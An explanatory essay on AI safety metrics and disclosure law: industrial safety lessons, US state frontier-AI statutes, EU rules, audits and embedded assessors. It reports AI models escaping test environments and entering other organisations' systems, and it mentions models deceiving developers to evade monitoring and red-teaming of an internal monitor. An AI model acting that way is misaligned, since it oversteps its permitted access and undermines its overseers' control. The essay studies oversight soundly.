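Even an accurate safety figure can mislead the people who collect it. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured more than 170. BP then appointed an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, and the panel reported in January 2007.

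The Baker Panel distinguished personal safety, which concerns common accidents such as falls, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. Before the disaster, BP had relied mainly on injury rates to judge both, and managers took the improvement in these rates as a sign that the refineries were under control. But a company can reduce falls with handrails and better boots, which do nothing to stop a tower from overfilling with flammable liquid. The panel noted that other companies made the same mistake. It also found that BP had some data on process safety but didn't understand or accept what the data implied about the risk of a major accident.

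BP's injury rate therefore misled the company's own managers, who had collected it largely for themselves. Similarly, an AI safety metric that fails to inform the public may not inform the developer's managers either. A developer's equivalent of the injury rate might be the share of harmful requests its model refuses. Such requests are frequent and easy to count, so the score can improve steadily while the company learns little about whether its sealed-off test environments would contain a capable model.

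Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff had seen signs that a test environment wasn't secure. As at BP, they didn't treat the evidence they had as a reason to stop.

### Transocean's safety bonuses

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. Eleven workers died, nine of them Transocean employees. In its proxy statement the following year, the company told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety, as measured by its rate of recorded incidents and their potential severity. Safety performance made up a quarter of the formula for executives' bonuses, and they received bonuses for that year's safety performance. After public criticism, senior executives donated the safety part of their bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

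A company's incident rate can fall in a year when it has a fatal disaster, because a death and a minor injury each count as one incident. Companies usually count incidents per 200,000 hours of work, roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. A hypothetical drilling company with 20,000 full-time employees and 200 minor injuries in one year has a rate of 1.0. If it has 170 minor injuries the next year and an explosion that kills ten people, the total is 180 and the rate falls to 0.9, so the company appears 10% safer.

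Weighting each incident by the harm it caused, as the measure of selective disclosure does for environmental damage, would reverse the result. If one death counted as much as 100 minor injuries, the company's total would rise from 200 to 1,170. Transocean's formula gave some weight to severity, but evidently not enough for one disaster to outweigh improvements elsewhere.

Bonuses for low injury counts can also discourage people from reporting injuries. Christensen and colleagues left minor injuries out of their mine study partly because workers who are paid for safety may not report them. Serious injuries are harder to hide, and misreporting them in mining can lead to prison.

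An AI developer that paid bonuses for a low number of incidents would give staff a reason to classify doubtful cases as something else. Its count might also treat a break-in at another company the same as a harmless error. The company could instead reward employees for finding incidents, but its published count would then rise.

### Harms too rare to count

Even in mining, serious injuries are rare at any one site. The typical mine in Christensen and colleagues' sample had none in a given year, and the researchers needed data from thousands of mines to detect a 13% change. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, and the worst harms they warn about have not happened.

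A clean record is therefore weak evidence about catastrophic risk. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 10% chance. The first has a 95% chance of getting through five years without one, and the second has a 59% chance. Someone who began with no idea which developer was safer, and then saw five clean years at one of them, would be only 62% confident that it was the safer one.

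Engineers in other industries also face rare disasters, but they often know more about the causes. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, consider nuclear power the closest parallel to advanced AI, but acknowledge that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear than those of a reactor meltdown. They cite research which found that serious safety problems persisted in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, despite formal compliance, because the system encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge".

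AI failures may also be more closely linked than accidents at separate mines. Tomei and colleagues point out that many products depend on the same few models, so one flaw could cause failures across several industries at once. Years of small, scattered incidents would give little warning of such a failure.

Other industries partly make up for the rarity of disasters by counting dangerous conditions. An imminent danger order, for example, records that a mine could have killed somebody before the owner fixed the problem, even if nobody was hurt. AI developers could similarly publish how often a model got out of a test environment, how long a safeguard was switched off by mistake, and how much of the models' work went unmonitored. These figures would come closer to measuring the danger than a count of catastrophes that stays at zero. However, a government inspector decides when miners have to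 leave, while OpenAI's own staff decided whether to stop a test that had set off an alert.

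## Laws and outside assessment

AI developers still do most of their own testing, but since January 2026 the law has required some of them to publish results, and outside assessors have worked inside two of the companies. These measures can make outsiders more certain that a developer ran a test, make it riskier for the developer to lie about the result, or limit its choice of which results to report.

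### Who must receive what

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the final version of the act in March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers have until 2028 to publish a framework and hire an auditor, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

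All three states regulate general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main duties apply to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Smaller developers must report serious incidents but need to publish only basic information, such as a model's intended uses and the languages it supports.

The European Union's AI Act covers models sold in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can show that they comply by following the Safety and Security chapter of a Code of Practice published by the European Commission. Meta refused to sign the code, but it must still comply with the Act.

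| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Safety framework; with each new model, summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and outsiders' part in them | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report from 2028 | Summaries of the framework and of reports on models, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Sent only to the regulator | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | The same | The same | Full frameworks, model reports and incident reports |
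| May be redacted | Trade secrets and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same | The same | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty for false statements | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading the regulator |
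| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The European system mainly informs regulators. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories to the EU's code of practice must keep technical documentation on each model for at least ten years and give it on request to the EU's AI Office and to companies that build products on the model. A business customer in Europe may therefore be entitled to information that the public can't get. The American state laws give the public more information than the European system does, but only in summary.

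Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that California and New York require identical frameworks, but the legal texts differ slightly. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" matters such as setting danger thresholds, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. That could give New York's attorney general a better case against a developer whose framework is full of phrases like "as appropriate".

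New York also requires unlisted developers to disclose more about their ownership than listed ones. An unlisted developer must tell the regulator who owns 5% or more of it, or has done so in the past five years. For a listed developer, the threshold is 50%, presumably because large shareholders of listed companies must already identify themselves to the SEC. New York officials will therefore learn who OpenAI's main owners are even if the company never publishes a prospectus.

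### Which tests a developer has to report

SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to publish its summaries by the day it gives outsiders access to a new model. Google broke no such law when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before its model card. A developer that did the same in California now would risk a penalty if its model was large enough to be covered. Calling the release experimental would help only if the developer could show that the release was mainly for development or evaluation.

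The developer also has to describe in its framework how it assesses catastrophic risk, then summarise the assessments it carried out under it. Readers can compare what the developer said it would test with what it reports, and so be more certain that it ran a particular test.

This can also limit which results the developer can choose to report, but only if the framework names the tests. A developer that named one test in advance would have to report that result, even if it did better on other tests. The developer writes the framework, though, so it could name five easy tests, run 45 harder ones as research, and summarise only the five, as long as the overall account wasn't misleading.

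The EU code gives developers less room to choose easy tests. In the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories accept that they will often have to use methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. They must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models.

A developer doesn't have to publish anything about a model it uses only internally, but the state laws require it to send officials summaries of any catastrophic-risk assessments of internal use, normally every three months. In California a developer can set a different reasonable schedule, while in New York the regulator has to agree to the change. These rules would cover a system like Anthropic's Model 2, which the public knows about only because Anthropic chose to mention it in its August risk report.

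### What a false claim would cost

In all three states, a developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither rule applies to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Unlike securities fraud, the offence doesn't depend on anyone buying or selling shares, so it covers a system card from OpenAI, which is unlisted, as fully as one from Anthropic.

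The penalties are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's annualised revenue in October was $81 billion, or $1 million every six and a half minutes.

Suppose a false claim about safeguards would earn a developer G in extra profit, the chance of getting caught is q, and the penalty is F. The penalty alone deters the lie only if

qF > G.

If the lie is worth $70 million and the penalty is $1 million, the penalty is too low to deter the developer even if it is certain to be caught. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum fine is $1.5 billion, so a chance of about 5% of being fined that much would be enough to deter it. But the Commission could impose much less than the maximum, and that fine is for misleading the regulator, not customers. An American developer might also face several penalties for related violations. It would probably worry more about losing customers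 and being sued than about the penalties, and a state's finding that it had lied would make both more likely.

Only the attorney general can seek the penalties, and the New York and Illinois laws state that they create no right for private parties to sue.

### The first year of SB 53

In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for California's SB 53 and said that its separate Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, California might not be able to punish the breach itself, though it could still punish a misleading statement about it.

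In the best-known accusation so far, which Fortune reported in February 2026, a watchdog group called The Midas Project said OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misalignment at that level, and that the company hadn't applied them. OpenAI denied any breach, saying the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

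A developer violates SB 53 if it fails to follow its own framework, so the state can enforce promises that were once voluntary. But the dispute was about what OpenAI had promised, and more precise wording would have made it easier to settle. The law also lets developers make material changes to their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a developer could drop a pledge to pause and still comply fully.

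### Incidents that the reporting rules miss

The three state laws share a narrow definition of a critical safety incident. It covers:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident
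- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk, unless a test was designed to bring out that behaviour.

None of the five break-ins that became public in 2026 is known to have hurt anyone or caused damage on that scale. Officials might place some of them under the last heading, but retrieving data from a Medicare portal doesn't obviously deceive OpenAI. The 15-day deadline therefore probably wouldn't have sped up OpenAI's warning to Australia. The laws also don't require a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its model entered.

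For qualifying incidents, New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so it couldn't spend weeks confirming the details before telling the state.

The incident reports are exempt from public records laws. California will instead publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027, followed by New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. Readers could compare these totals with developers' own disclosures. If California counted four incidents in a year and developers had published only one, readers would know that developers had not published the other three, and could become more suspicious of companies that had disclosed none.

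### Employees who report problems

California protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. A contract that prevents such a report is also illegal. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

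Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. An officer or director accused of wrongdoing doesn't receive the report about them. The quarterly rule may be the most useful part, because it gets warnings to the board even when managers would rather withhold them.

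The bill the Illinois Senate passed has almost the same protections, according to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly. New York's act has no whistleblower section. The California section doesn't protect a researcher who goes to a newspaper, and other staff have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The protections make it more likely that somebody will expose a false claim, which raises q in the formula above.

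### When a safety claim matters to investors

US securities law can apply to a system card or a blog post as well as a prospectus, because a listed company can mislead investors through any statement they might reasonably rely on. A specific false claim, such as an incorrect jailbreak rate, would carry more legal risk than a claim to "take safety seriously", which courts usually consider too vague for an investor to rely on.

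Under Regulation FD, a listed company that gives material information to selected investors must generally publish it too, unless those investors agree to keep it confidential. Since November, Anthropic has had to consider this rule before sharing an important test result with a large shareholder.

Whether any of this applies depends on materiality. For uncertain events, the Supreme Court's test in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) weighs the probability of the event against its size. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion finds a weakness with a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would cost the company $20 billion and everyone else $500 billion. The expected loss is $200 million for the company, or 0.02% of its value, and $5 billion for everyone else. A reasonable investor might not care about the company's expected loss, and the test leaves out the loss to everyone else.

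Courts don't use a fixed percentage to decide whether a failure is material, and a small failure can be material if it reveals something important about the managers, so a developer that sells itself on safety may have more to disclose. But materiality is still a test of what matters to people as investors. Under all three state laws, by contrast, a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as damage to property, so investors' losses can't turn an incident into a catastrophe.

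*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI disclosure rules modeled on the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule. That rule requires a listed company to report a cyber incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material, and to describe each year how it manages cyber risks. Strauss and colleagues would add a similar item for AI incidents, an annual section on how the company governs AI, and SEC guidance on what counts as material.

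Strauss and colleagues' evidence includes a count of Form 8-K filings on AI, few of which discussed safety. Of the filings with enough text to judge, an AI model rated 4,952 as positive in tone, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral. Companies thus used the form mostly for good news, though this is partly because many of the filings announced new business deals. Companies put most filings about AI's effects on the company under a voluntary catch-all heading, which Strauss and colleagues interpret as confusion about where such news belongs.

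A dedicated item would remove that excuse for not reporting. It might still miss the incidents that worry the public most, because a company would report only events with a meaningful effect on its business. The proposal's examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage and the loss of access to a supplier's model. Google could reasonably have argued that its model's brief entry into three other companies' systems had no such effect on Alphabet. The mine-safety rule avoided this problem by having no materiality threshold.

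Strauss and colleagues say that the cybersecurity rule has made reports faster and easier to compare, and that companies seem to be spending more on cybersecurity, but they don't show that breaches became rarer. The new item would not have applied to OpenAI, which is unlisted, so they also want to reverse parts of the 2012 JOBS Act, which let large companies stay private. The act raised the number of shareholders that triggers public reporting from 500 to 2,000, and excluded employees paid in shares from the count. Among other changes, they suggest requiring a company to register once it has raised $1 billion privately, a point Anthropic would have reached years before it listed.

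### What an auditor can confirm

Disclosure laws can't ensure that a published result is right. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much trust an audit deserves. At AAL-1, the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and, soon, AAL-2 for the leading ones. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

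Even the best current assessments therefore can't rule out that a developer is hiding something important. The levels would at least stop a company from presenting a brief test of one model as an inspection of the whole business. Under the proposal, conclusions would also expire when the facts behind them change, since a model update can make an audit out of date within days.

Illinois is the first state to require audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the company has "substantially complied" with the Act's requirements on frameworks and reports. An auditor could truthfully pass a developer that had followed a weak framework and published accurate summaries of alarming results. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* therefore overstates the law when it describes these as safety audits of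 frontier models.

The audit should still make outsiders more certain that the developer ran the tests it promised. The auditor can see the unredacted versions of what the company published and must report material deviations. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over safety, which gives an outsider a chance to notice if the developer has left it unclear who is responsible.

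The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but it can't make the payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Even so, only a few companies are large enough to need this audit, so an auditor that lost one client would struggle to replace it. An auditor with two clients paying equal fees would lose half its income from this work by offending one. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests standard contracts to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a national body to supervise auditors. Several of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI or might sell audits, so they would benefit from more demand for audits, though not from all of these restrictions.

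Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send that version to the state. The developer chooses the redactions, and even the attorney general is ordinarily entitled only to the redacted report. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who knows whether the developer removed trade secrets or embarrassing findings.

### Assessors inside the company

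Most outside assessors have tested models with the same kind of access as customers, so they can't see whether a company's monitoring would catch an agent misbehaving on the company's own network. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that independent assessors usually work in the developer's offices, with roughly the access of an employee who does similar work. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

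METR ran the first pilot in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. This is good evidence that an insider can find problems a system card would miss, but the pilot involved only one person, one company and part of one system.

METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

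An assessor's findings depend heavily on who selects the material. Suppose one transcript in 1,000 shows serious misconduct. An assessor who reads 1,300 transcripts chosen at random has a 73% chance of seeing at least one that shows it. If the developer chooses the 1,300, the chance could be zero, and the assessor might honestly report finding nothing.

Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessments. Assessors could ask for whatever they need, and the developer would have to explain any refusal. They would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the assessors would say whether the removals affected their conclusions. This would greatly reduce the developer's freedom to choose among results, since the assessors would see the tests it would rather not publish.

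In practice, outside assessors have worked under weaker terms. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its risk report, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR has said that it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, which gives it one less reason to please them, but it still needs access. An assessor that publishes a harsh report may not be invited back, and then nobody else can finish the work. A law that guaranteed access would solve this problem better than changing who pays.

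In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having embedded assessors on an ongoing basis, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expressed general support. Until the companies publish the terms, outsiders can't tell whether the assessors will be free to report bad news.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and NDTV Profit. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding".

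An outside auditor could make readers more certain that a developer had run its tests, depending on what the auditor is allowed to see and publish. The board committee would change little at Anthropic, which already has one for safety and risk. The accord creates no penalty for lying, but existing law may provide one. California prohibits misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and a false claim to have followed the accord could count as one. A developer that abandoned the accord without saying so would be harder to punish.

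### How disclosure rules could backfire

A company can meet many of these requirements without telling readers anything useful. It complies with part of SB 53 by publishing its web address, a means of contact and a model's release date. For the more important items, the law requires summaries but doesn't specify how detailed they must be. Supporters of audits share this worry, and *Frontier AI Auditing* lists the risk of a "checkbox exercise" among its most urgent challenges. Illinois at least requires machine-readable summaries, which should make it easier for reviewers to compare developers and notice what is missing.

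Stricter rules could also make companies less candid, because a developer that faces a penalty for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less. After The Midas Project's complaint, a cautious lawyer would advise replacing an ambiguous commitment with a weaker one rather than a clearer one. Lawmakers could prevent this by setting a minimum that every framework must contain, but they would then have to decide which tests matter, and tests become outdated within months. New York compromises by demanding detail, which leaves the choice of tests to the developer but gives the state grounds to object to a vague answer.

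The danger that criminals will use published details is easier to manage. A developer that removes something under the state laws must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. Readers can then distinguish a result the developer considers too dangerous to publish from a test it may never have run. But if officials never ask to see the originals, a developer could label an embarrassing result a security risk, and readers would have no way to tell.
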